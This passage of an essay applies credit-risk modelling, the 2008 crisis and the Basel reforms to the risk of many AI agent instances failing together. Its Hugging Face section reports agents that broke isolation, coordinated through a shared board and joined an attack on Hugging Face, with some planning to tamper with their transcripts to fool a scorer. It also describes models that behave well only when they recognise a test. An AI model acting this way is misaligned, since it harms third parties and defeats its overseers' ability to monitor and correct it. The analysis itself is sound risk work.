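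Alternatively, the process may have changed. If lending standards have slipped and p is now 3 percent, a default rate of 4.6 percent or more will occur about once every five years, and the rate in a typical year will be 2.1 percent. A single bad year fits either explanation. If years were independent, two in a row would have a chance of about 1 in 1,900 under the old process and 1 in 25 under the new one. Recessions often last longer than a year, so two bad years are weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The lender can learn more by checking whether the loans have changed.

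Contagion, where one failure raises the chance of others, breaks a different part of the model, because failures then stay correlated even for someone who knows the common factor M exactly. Suppose each failure causes κ further failures on average. Those cause κ² more, and so on, so one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ)

The total is 2 for κ = 0.5 and 5 for κ = 0.8. At κ = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and failures can keep spreading until no instances are left to fail or someone intervenes.

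Suppose the fleet of 10,000 instances still averages one failure a day, but half of the failures start on their own and each failure causes an average of 0.5 more. Ten or more failures then occur on about one day in 100, and none on 61 percent of days. The one-factor model with ρ = 0.15 gave similar figures, with ten or more failures on one day in 64 and none on 65 percent of days. An operator could therefore fit ρ to failures caused by contagion without noticing the mistake. The mistake would matter in an emergency, because isolating the first failed instance prevents later failures under contagion but not those caused by a common factor.

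### House prices and lending standards

US house prices fell by roughly a quarter between 2006 and 2012. Earlier falls covered by mortgage records had been regional. One interpretation is that the national fall was a bad draw of the common factor. On this view, once prices fell, defaults rose about as much as existing research implied, and the analysts' mistake was to think such a large fall almost impossible.

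But lenders had also changed how they chose borrowers. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied securitised subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, the interest rates on new loans depended increasingly on "hard" information, such as credit scores. A default model fitted to the early years, when securitisation was low, predicted too few defaults in later years. Its errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, little documentation or large loans relative to the house price.

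"Soft" information matters most for these borrowers. According to the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, an article on the research, this includes how secure a borrower's job is and whether large expenses are coming. A lender learns such things by talking to the borrower. If it will sell the loan to someone who sees only the credit score, it has less reason to ask.

Suppose, for example, that 100 applicants have the same credit score. Of these, 70 have steady jobs and a 5 percent chance of default, while 30 have insecure jobs and a 20 percent chance. A careful loan officer rejects the 30, so the records show a default rate of 5 percent for that score. If the lender later accepts everyone, the rate rises to 9.5 percent, but a model fitted to those records still predicts 5 percent.

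In the version published in 2015, Rajan and colleagues describe this as a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that statistical relationships can break down when people change their behaviour. They found that lenders came to set interest rates using only the variables they reported to investors, and ignored other information relevant to default. Investors' reliance on a few reported numbers helped make those numbers less reliable. Default models have also failed when private securitisation hardly existed, so securitisation can't be the whole explanation.

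In the one-factor model, this change is an error in p that all the new loans share. Old records of how defaults respond to house prices may still be useful, but the old default rate for a given credit score is no longer useful.

### The hedges that failed in May 2005

Prices in the market for company debt changed abruptly two years before the mortgage crisis. On 5 May 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the debt of General Motors and Ford to junk. Neither company defaulted that year and there was no recession, but investors became more worried about trouble at individual companies relative to a general downturn. The correlation implied by the prices of junior tranches fell sharply.

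This hurt hedge funds and bank trading desks that had invested in junior tranches and bought insurance on mezzanine tranches. The junior tranche paid a high return, and if default probabilities rose, gains on the insurance were supposed to offset its losses. Traders used the Gaussian copula to calculate how much insurance they needed, assuming ρ would stay the same.

The table shows this problem in a $100 pool of many loans, with the same $6 junior and mezzanine tranches and 50 percent recovery as the earlier 100-loan pool.

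| Assumptions | Expected loss, junior | Expected loss, mezzanine |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, ρ = 0.20 | $2.23 | $0.23 |
| p = 6%, ρ = 0.20 | $2.59 | $0.35 |
| p = 5%, ρ = 0.10 | $2.43 | $0.07 |

When p rises to 6 percent, the expected loss grows by 36 cents on the junior tranche and 12 cents on the mezzanine tranche. A trader who owns one junior tranche therefore buys insurance on three mezzanine tranches, so that the gain on the insurance offsets the loss on the junior tranche. If ρ falls to 0.10 instead, the junior tranche loses about 20 cents of value and the insurance loses about 48 cents. The hedged trader loses about 68 cents in total, more than three times as much as a trader who bought no insurance.

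Feedback then made the losses worse. Many funds held the same position, and as some sold their junior tranches and closed out the insurance, they moved prices further against the rest.

The market's implied ρ changed, although the model treats it as a constant. No wave of defaults had occurred, so a longer default record would not have helped the traders anticipate the change.

### Contagion between companies

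Some corporate defaults are clearly contagious, but it is much harder to tell how much of the clustering in default records comes from contagion.

In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues examined US corporate defaults from 1979 to 2004. They estimated how each company's default risk changed over time, then rescaled time so that it ran faster when total risk was high. If these estimated risks explained all the correlation between defaults, defaults would arrive at a constant average rate on the rescaled clock. The data did not fit this pattern, and showed some evidence of clustering beyond what the estimated risks explained.

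Contagion could explain that result, but so could a common factor missing from the risk estimates. Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in Corporate Defaults*, used different explanatory variables and found no need for contagion. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the Sources of Default Clustering*, allowed for a hidden common factor and still found contagion important.

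A default record gives the date of each failure but rarely its cause. Investigators of AI failures can have better evidence because agents leave logs of the messages they read and the reasoning they produced before acting.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a software service they shared. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

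Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI published its own technical report the same month. Together, the reports contain evidence of a common factor, a changed process and contagion.

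The common factor was a set of tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that could not complete their task looked for ways to cheat, and many of them found the board while looking.

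OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, partly because doing so sometimes earned them rewards. Some of this training took place while an earlier, unintended message board existed. A test of the model from early in that run would have understated the risk.

The clearest sign of contagion came on 11 July, when participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one agent showed a working way into Hugging Face. Some agents took assignments from others, and each agent's discoveries became available to all. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

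Shared weights probably made this contagion stronger. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so a message that persuaded one was likely to persuade many others. A credit model with a single correlation parameter ρ can't represent how one agent's success changes what the others try to do.

The 90 percent figure is unsuitable as an estimate for AI fleets in general because it covers only 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board, and those that did were disproportionately ones that had already started looking for a way to cheat. Most of the agents that joined did not do so simply to copy others. Wijk and colleagues classified the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. Of these, 97 wanted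 information about the scoring system or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

These classifications are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The overall sequence of events is better established than the motives because it also appears in the messages.

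Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Agents first built a message board in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to another, but they let the test continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed some of the routes agents had used and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages. Closing the old routes had not changed the agents' tendency to look for others, so the evidence from May and June was still a valid warning.

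### Agents that did not run together

Other experiments suggest that language models are sometimes less prone to herding than people. According to a column in Mint, the European Central Bank economists Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti simulated investors for their paper *Ex Machina*. The investors had to decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund before others did, much like depositors in a bank run.

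Investors controlled by simple trial-and-error learning programs tended to all stay or all withdraw, and they sometimes withdrew when the fund's condition gave them no reason to. Investors controlled by language models formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so only some of them withdrew.

Nagaraj and Lee report a similar result from Hansen and Lee (2025), who repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for people. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and follow the crowd, appeared in at most 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of people's.

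These results are compatible with the Hugging Face incident. The simulated investors had useful information of their own or had to guess what others would do. The agents on the message board mostly had tasks they could not solve, and they could read about a method that appeared to work. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents follow the crowd when their own evidence is weak, and that using different models does not prevent this. The behavior depends on whether the agents interact, so an operator should separate agents that don't need to communicate.

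Agents can also act together without communicating, if they apply the same rule to the same signal. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI wealth managers that trade for many clients. The effective number of independent views among them is

1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's circumstances, c is the share of the remainder that all AI providers have in common, and H is the chance that two agents use the same provider. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, millions of agents have about as much diversity as two independent investors. Spreading the agents evenly over an unlimited number of providers would raise the equivalent number of investors only to 3.5.

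In the simulation, agents that shared an opinion mostly moved money from one share to another, so their similar views did not cause market-wide selling. They sold shares in general when automatic risk rules required it, for example after a rise in volatility. Replacing the existing mix of providers with ten equal ones changed the worst market falls caused by agents by 0.2 percent, with a margin of error of 5 percent. Together, varying the risk rules, spreading sales over five days and capping total trading in stressed markets reduced those falls by 63 percent.

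The division of agents among providers did matter when one provider failed. False information lowered the market by up to 1.05 percent when it reached only the largest provider, which had 80 percent of the agents, and by 0.19 percent when it reached one of ten equal providers.

Ordinary market data barely showed the risk. Annual volatility was 19.5 percent without AI agents and 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market. But when Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 percent, the total fall was 8.6 percentage points larger. In the longer decline of 2008, it was 1.5 points smaller because agents sold early and bought back before the bottom.

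The simulation also includes feedback, since agents sell when prices fall and their sales lower prices further. Under simplified assumptions, the total effect follows the same 1/(1 − κ) formula as contagion. Even in a severe version where every agent used the risk rules, κ reached only about 0.06, which would add about 6 percent to an initial fall. Most of the danger therefore came from the agents' simultaneous first response, which a common factor can represent.

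Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the market consists of 20 large US companies. It also has no traders who anticipate the agents' sales, and such traders could make the falls smaller or larger. The results are evidence that shared rules can matter more than shared models, but they are less useful for forecasting the next crash.

### How much old evidence is worth after a change

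How much an earlier record still tells the operator depends on what has changed.

After a model update, the old version's known weaknesses are a better guide to the new version's behavior than its clean record. Related versions often fail in similar ways, so the new version may well have inherited an old flaw. It may also have new flaws that no test of the old version could reveal. One example is the rise in probing during OpenAI's training run, which happened within the training of a single model.

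If an operator gives instances new permissions, the old log may still show how often they misread an instruction. But it is a poor guide to the resulting harm, because a mistake that once spoiled a draft might now send a payment. New permissions also let the instances do things they could not do before, so even the old failure rate may be too low.

When new users change the mix of questions, the operator can sometimes adjust the old failure rate to match. Suppose instances fail on 0.1 percent of billing questions and 2 percent of legal ones. If legal questions grow from 5 to 50 percent of the work, and billing questions make up the rest, the expected failure rate rises from about 0.2 to 1.05 percent. This works only if the questions within each category stay the same. Subprime lenders' records did not meet that condition, because borrowers with a given credit score had become riskier.

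A record of past attacks is weak evidence of future risk once attackers adapt. Suppose each version of a malicious message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating a model. If the chances are independent, an attacker who tries 30,000 versions on a private copy has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and the operator sees none of the attempts. The attacker could then send that version to every instance at once, turning a tiny failure rate into a common shock. Past attacks still reveal weaknesses to fix, but the share of them that failed does not predict whether the next one will succeed.

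If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are unreliable. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but fails 1 percent of the time when it believes the work is real. Its measured failure rate will be 0.1 percent, a tenth of its rate in real work. All copies share this tendency, so the whole fleet would be riskier from the first day of use than its tests indicated.

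The Hugging Face agents are indirect evidence that models adjust to what they think a test will check. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. OpenAI was not actually using such a scorer.

Results can also be worse in a test than in normal use. OpenAI reports that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can drop more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, though OpenAI made the measurement itself. It also means that an operator who changes the setup needs to measure the failure rate again.

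The pre-2008 error is therefore likely to recur, and more often, because an AI fleet can change several times while a lender collects one year of default data. However, AI operators usually know the date of an update or a new permission, whereas lending standards declined gradually and investors could not see the decline in the figures they received. An operator can restart its count of clean days at each known change, although it may then never have more than a few weeks of relevant data. It will get no notice when an attacker finds a new method or agents begin to learn from one another.

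## Reforms after 2008 and what could carry over

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, raised capital requirements for trading and for pools of tranches in 2009, then agreed the larger package known as Basel III between 2010 and 2017. Most of these reforms limit the damage from a wrong estimate of default correlation rather than make the estimate more accurate. This makes them useful to AI operators, who have hardly any data for estimating how likely instances are to fail together.

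### Data from calm years

Banks set the capital for their trading portfolios with value at risk (VaR), the ten-day loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1 time in 100. They usually calculated it from recent prices, so a calm year produced a low figure. In 2009 the Basel Committee required a second VaR, calculated from twelve months of severe market stress, and made banks hold capital for the sum of the two.

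Suppose the daily change in a portfolio's value has a standard deviation of 1 percent in calm markets and 3 percent in a crisis. If daily changes are normal and independent, the ten-day VaR is 7.4 percent of the portfolio in calm markets and 22.1 percent in a crisis. The reform raises the base for the capital charge from 7.4 to 29.4 percent, and the crisis part doesn't shrink when markets are calm.

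A 2019 version of the standard replaces both figures with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes in a stress period. For normally distributed losses, this average is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the old measure's 2.33. The average is higher when the distribution has fat tails.

The record of these models is mixed. In a test that the Basel Committee published in 2013, large banks calculated capital for the same hypothetical trading portfolio, and their results ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million, partly because national supervisors had imposed different multipliers. Stress data helps most when the next crisis resembles an old one. In March 2020, many banks' trading losses repeatedly exceeded their VaR, and European supervisors softened the usual penalties.

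Before the crisis, Basel II already required banks to add a margin for estimation error to their estimated default probabilities, and a larger one where the data were poor. In 2017, European Banking Authority guidelines split this margin into three parts, covering faulty data, changes in lending standards or policies, and sampling error. A lender that loosened its standards would therefore have to raise its estimate before any extra defaults appeared. Banks don't add such a margin to the correlation ρ, because the rules set ρ for them.

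An AI operator could use both ideas. It could plan for the failure rate that testers measured with planted hazards, instead of the rate without them, and add a margin that depends on how long the current version has run. After T days without a fleet-wide failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the daily chance of one is about 3/T, which is still roughly 1 in 10 after a month. These limits are far too high to serve as forecasts, but an operator could use them to decide how quickly to extend a new version's permissions.

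### Correlation set too low

Basel III raised ρ for loans to some financial firms. Banks must multiply the prescribed correlation by 1.25 when the borrower is a regulated financial firm with at least $100 billion in assets or an unregulated financial firm of any size. The Basel Committee had found that the asset values of financial firms were at least 25 percent more correlated than those of other companies.

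With a default probability p of 1 percent, raising the correlation ρ from 0.20 to 0.25 raises the 99.9th-percentile default rate from about 14.6 to 18.4 percent. Once the bank subtracts the expected 1 percent, its required capital is about 28 percent higher. The mortgage correlation stayed at 0.15, with no adjustment for regional lenders.

Three US banks with more than $100 billion in assets (Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic) failed within two months in 2023. The failures fit the view that large financial firms get into trouble together, but three cases are too few to tell whether 1.25 is the right multiplier.

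For the earlier fleet of 10,000 instances with ρ = 0.15, multiplying ρ by the same 1.25 would raise the 99.9th-percentile figure from 31 failures a day to 41. An operator who planned for 41 would still be unprepared for a faulty update, which could make all 10,000 instances fail in one day.

### Tranches of tranches

Under Basel II, a bank that used internal ratings could hold as little as 56 cents of capital for every $100 of the safest AAA tranches. The committee revised the securitisation rules in 2014, and the simplest of the new methods uses neither a rating nor a correlation. It starts from K, the capital that the bank would need if it held the whole pool of loans itself. A tranche needs a full dollar of capital for every dollar of its claims that lies below K. For claims at a distance x above K, the charge per dollar falls gradually:

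charge = e^(−x/(sK))

The committee set s at 1 for ordinary pools and 1.5 for pools of tranches. The table applies the formula to the $100 pool from the earlier example, with K = $8. The last column keeps K at $8 to isolate the effect of s, although a real pool of mezzanine tranches would have a much higher K.

| Tranche | Capital, pool of loans (s = 1) | Capital, pool of tranches (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
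| Junior (first $6) | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Mezzanine (next $6) | $5.15 | $5.40 |
| Senior (remaining $88) | $4.85 | $8.59 |
| All tranches | $16.00 | $19.99 |

The total capital charge is K(1 + s), so banks need twice as much capital to hold a pool of loans once it is sliced into tranches. The extra capital covers possible errors in judging how the risk divides between the tranches. Under the old charge, the senior tranche could have needed only 49 cents of capital.

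For pools of tranches, banks can't use their own models or agency ratings, and they must hold capital of at least 8 percent against every slice. A bank can no longer make mezzanine tranches look safer than ordinary company loans by pooling and slicing them again. These products have become rare since 2008, but investors had stopped trusting them before the rule arrived, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed lower capital requirements for some senior tranches of ordinary pools, to revive the market.

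AI operators also build layers, for example when one agent checks the work of forty groups of agents. If all of them run on the same model, the operator could follow the committee and not count the checker as a safeguard. It would lose some protection, because a checker with a separate context catches some errors, but it would not have to estimate how often the checker and the groups fail together.

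### Stress tests

In a stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession or market crash and calculates what each bank would lose in it. The supervisor doesn't have to estimate how likely the event is, and the scenario can include conditions that have never occurred. US regulators tested the 19 largest banks in early 2009 and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Dodd-Frank, the financial reform law of 2010, required such tests regularly.

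Passing a stress test has not always meant that a bank was safe. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the European test of July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The Federal Reserve's scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low interest rates in a crisis, but the banks that failed in 2023 were in trouble because rates had risen.

Stress test results can also become predictable. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2016) found that banks' projected losses were almost perfectly correlated from one year's test to the next. A bank that can predict its result can adjust its portfolio to the test, and the test then reveals little new information.

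Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that bought or guaranteed a large share of US mortgages, show the risk of using a stress-test model that is public and never changes. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reports that their regulator did not update the model's equations as the mortgage market changed, and that the test's house-price scenario was too mild. The test found both companies adequately capitalised until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008.

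This history bears on a change the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized on 30 September to make its bank stress test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. The board voted 6 to 1, according to Campbell's (2026) *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Federal Reserve will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to its models, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results.

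The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50 percent without much effect on their total. Averaging alone could reduce volatility by about this much. If yearly results are independent, the yearly change in a two-year average is half the difference between this year's result and the one two years earlier, so its standard deviation is half that of the yearly change in unaveraged results. Averaging also makes the requirements respond more slowly to new risks. Governor Michael Barr voted against the change and said it would significantly weaken the test.

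Averaging an AI fleet's test results from before and after an update would be a mistake. If the old version failed on 1 percent of tasks under a shared shock and the new version fails on 5 percent, the 3 percent average is neither version's failure rate. Publishing the exact test would also do more harm than in banking, because a developer could train the model on it. A regulator could instead publish the kinds of shock and keep the details secret.

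Another part of the US change carries over more easily. Banks with large trading portfolios will face two market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will use whichever causes the larger loss. An operator could similarly expose a test fleet to a malicious message and, separately, to a broken tool, and plan for the worse result.

Since 2010, British regulators have required many firms to run reverse stress tests, in which a firm supposes that its business has collapsed and works backwards to the events that could have caused it. Firms rarely publish the results, so there is little evidence on how well these tests work. They seem well suited to AI fleets, because an operator can trace the causes through its own records. The operator could suppose that its fleet made 5,000 wrong payments in one day, then list every update, data feed and permission that would make them possible. If a single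 change to one feed would be enough to cause them, the operator has found a common shock without estimating any probability.

### Limits that need no correlation estimate

The leverage ratio in Basel III requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, however safe they appear. The $200,000 mortgage in the earlier example needed about $5,000 of capital under the Basel II formula. If a bank held only such mortgages, the leverage ratio would raise this to $6,000 per mortgage, and a lower estimate of p could not reduce it.

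Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, looked back at about 100 large banks and found that a simple measure, leverage before the crisis, predicted failure better than the risk-based capital ratio did. But a leverage limit ignores risk, so it gives banks a reason to prefer risky loans, as the 1988 accord did.

The output floor, agreed in 2017, limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Its total risk-weighted assets, which determine that requirement, can't fall below 72.5 percent of the amount calculated under the standard rules. If the standard rules would require $10 billion of capital and the bank's own models give a figure of $6 billion, the bank needs $7.25 billion.

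The committee had reason to distrust the models. In 2013 it compared how 32 large banks assessed loans, including loans to the same borrowers. Differences in the banks' practices could move a reported capital ratio of 10 percent up or down by as much as 2 percentage points, although 22 of the banks were within 1 point. Up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights on loans reflected real differences in what the banks held, so the models did capture information about risk. The floor keeps much of that information while limiting how far the models can lower capital.

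The AI counterpart of the leverage ratio is a cap on what a fleet can do. Suppose an operator lets only 200 of its 10,000 instances send payments, and its payment system blocks anything above $1,000 per instance per day. The fleet can then lose at most $200,000 a day through payments, whether ρ is 0 or 1. The cap works only if a system outside the model enforces it, since a fault shared by every copy could also make every copy ignore an instruction to stay under the cap.

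A limit on the average number of failures helps less. If a fleet averages one failure a day, it can have ten or more failures on at most one day in ten, because any more such days would push the average above one. This bound holds however correlated the failures are, but one day in ten is too often to reassure an incident team.

A regulator's cap on the number of instances can have the same side effect as the leverage ratio, because operators then have a reason to give each instance more power. Limits on permissions, or on the total amount a fleet can move, avoid this.

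Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that US banks currently hold no capital against the unused part of credit lines they can cancel at any time. Regulators want them to hold capital against 10 percent of it, arguing that banks may not cancel the lines in a crisis. Operators who count on switching off an AI agent before it does harm similarly assume that they will act in time. An agent's permission to delete files is an exposure even while unused if nobody can withdraw it in time.

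### The state of the Basel rules

Basel III is an agreement between supervisors, and each jurisdiction decides when and how to apply it. By the end of 2026, none of the three largest Western banking jurisdictions had fully applied the final package.

| Jurisdiction | Position |
|---|---|
| European Union | Most of the package has applied since January 2025, and the output floor reaches 72.5 percent in 2030. The EU postponed the new market-risk rules twice, to January 2027. |
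| United Kingdom | The Bank of England set January 2027 as the start date for most of the package, with a later date for internal market-risk models. |
| United States | Regulators proposed new rules in March 2026 but had not made them final by 1 December. |

In the United States, the March proposals replaced a 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The 2023 plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20 percent, and the March proposals would lower them by about 5 percent, according to Portfolio.hu. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

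Banks had lobbied hard against the 2023 plan. In a joint statement described by the ABA Banking Journal, 16 business groups sought changes to the Basel rules, the surcharge on the largest banks, stress tests and leverage requirements, arguing that these would improve access to credit. Nearly all Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee also sent a letter urging regulators to avoid restricting credit unnecessarily, according to the committee's *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025).

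Some of the relaxation may be justified, since capital has a cost and the original figures were partly based on judgement. But pressure to loosen the rules increased as the crisis grew more distant, and a long period without a crisis is poor evidence that banks need less capital. AI rules could weaken in the same way after a few years without a large joint failure.

### Validation, ratings and incentives

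Several reforms deal with people who misuse a model or have no reason to question it. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on model risk, asking banks to have independent experts examine their models. But in January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new VaR model for a portfolio of credit derivatives, many of them based on tranches, and the portfolio's reported VaR fell by about half. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look less volatile. The bank's reviewers had approved the model under pressure from the business, and the portfolio eventually lost about $6 billion.

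The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. It also recommends extra analysis when a bank uses a model for a new purpose. That advice would have applied to a company bond model extended to mortgage securities.

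The guidance recommends that banks assess model risk in aggregate, including shared data, assumptions and methods that could make several models wrong at once. This closely resembles the problem of joint AI failure. However, a footnote excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agents. The guidance is also unenforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the same text with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI.

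The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework describes steps that banks "may" or "could" take and, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes, creates no new requirements.

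The OCC (2026) framework ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences of a failure. A simple agent that can start transactions may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts documents. The OCC states that it does not require banks to add up their AI risk. Separate guidance for US banks covers aggregate risk but leaves out AI agents.

The Dodd-Frank Act addressed a different kind of misuse by telling US regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and making the rating agencies easier to sue. Issuers still pay for most ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that ratings of company bonds became lower but less informative, with more false warnings. They suggest that the agencies were protecting their reputations. An AI evaluator who fears blame could likewise fail almost every model, leaving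 operators with little information about which one to avoid.

Risk-retention rules require a firm that turns loans into securities to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. US regulators exempted pools of mortgages that meet certain lending standards, and in 2018 a court exempted many managers of company-loan CDOs. A firm that holds its share of the risk only in the junior tranche has a strong reason to avoid bad loans, but it benefits if defaults are more likely to coincide. If it keeps 5 percent of every tranche instead, it bears its share of the losses whether or not defaults coincide.

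An AI developer could similarly accept liability for a fixed share of all the losses its model causes. If it paid only each customer's first losses, up to a low limit, it would have little reason to prevent a failure that hits every customer at once.

### Which AI counterparts deserve priority

**Limits on instances and permissions** come first, because they work even if every estimate of correlation is wrong. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion by adapting bank risk management to AI fleets. An operator decides how much containment a fleet needs, instead of how much capital, because money set aside can't undo an irreversible action. They prove that only prevention, or cutting the shared dependence, lowers the part of the risk common to the whole fleet. The proof assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible action, but sometimes it can, for instance when a person has to approve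 a payment before it goes out.

They also expect operators to invest too little in prevention, because each bears only part of the harm when its failure spreads to others. This is an argument for regulation, although their numbers are illustrative.

Software companies already often limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a small share of machines first. If an operator updates 100 of its 10,000 instances and waits a day, a fault that appears immediately disables 100 instances instead of all 10,000. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its faulty security update in 2024. A flaw that needs a rare trigger would still reach the whole fleet.

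By June, US bank examiners were also asking about kill switches and limits on what AI systems can reach, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that the questions extended to how banks stop AI agents from exceeding their authority, and that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

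**Tests under induced shared shocks** are the next priority. They can produce the kind of data on bad conditions that mortgage lenders never had, and they can reveal contagion if the instances run together. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require chaos testing where applicable, which means having engineers deliberately break parts of a system. They also want regulators and the Lloyd's insurance market to commission scenarios for AI catastrophes, much as bank supervisors write scenarios for recessions. Existing experiments such as Lia and Dipta's give each agent its own simulated world, so testing a whole fleet under one shock would go a step further.

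**Direct measurement of joint failure** avoids assuming that a copula has the right shape, but it works only for small groups. For a chain of m agents that must all succeed, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows that individual success rates alone cannot guarantee that the chain will ever succeed if their average is below 1 − 1/m, which is 75 percent for four agents. Below that threshold, the operator has to record how often the agents succeed together.

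The paper also offers a test that doesn't assume missions are independent. An operator can check the results after every mission and stop at any time. In simulations, the test wrongly certified a system at most 4.7 percent of the time. Such methods suit backup agents and chains of agents, whose joint failures happen often enough to be counted, but they can't measure a fleet-wide failure that happens once in 100,000 days.

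**Independent validation** makes the other measures more credible, but it can't supply missing data. The law already requires some of it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Neither law specifically requires an estimate of how many copies of a model could fail together. An EU law on digital resilience comes closer for finance. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to assess their dependence on single technology providers.

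FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked how its technology examinations should deal with AI agents. But US bank regulators have also recently adopted policies that limit examiners' powers, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged them to reverse. The JPMorgan case suggests that validators have little effect if they can't insist on changes.

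**Add-ons for uncertainty** come last because someone has to choose their size with almost no evidence, but they are still better than treating an estimate as exact. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers add a charge for accumulation risk to the price of AI cover. This would at least make a company pay more for relying on the same model as everyone else. They doubt that ordinary insurance is enough for the most extreme losses, and suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees.
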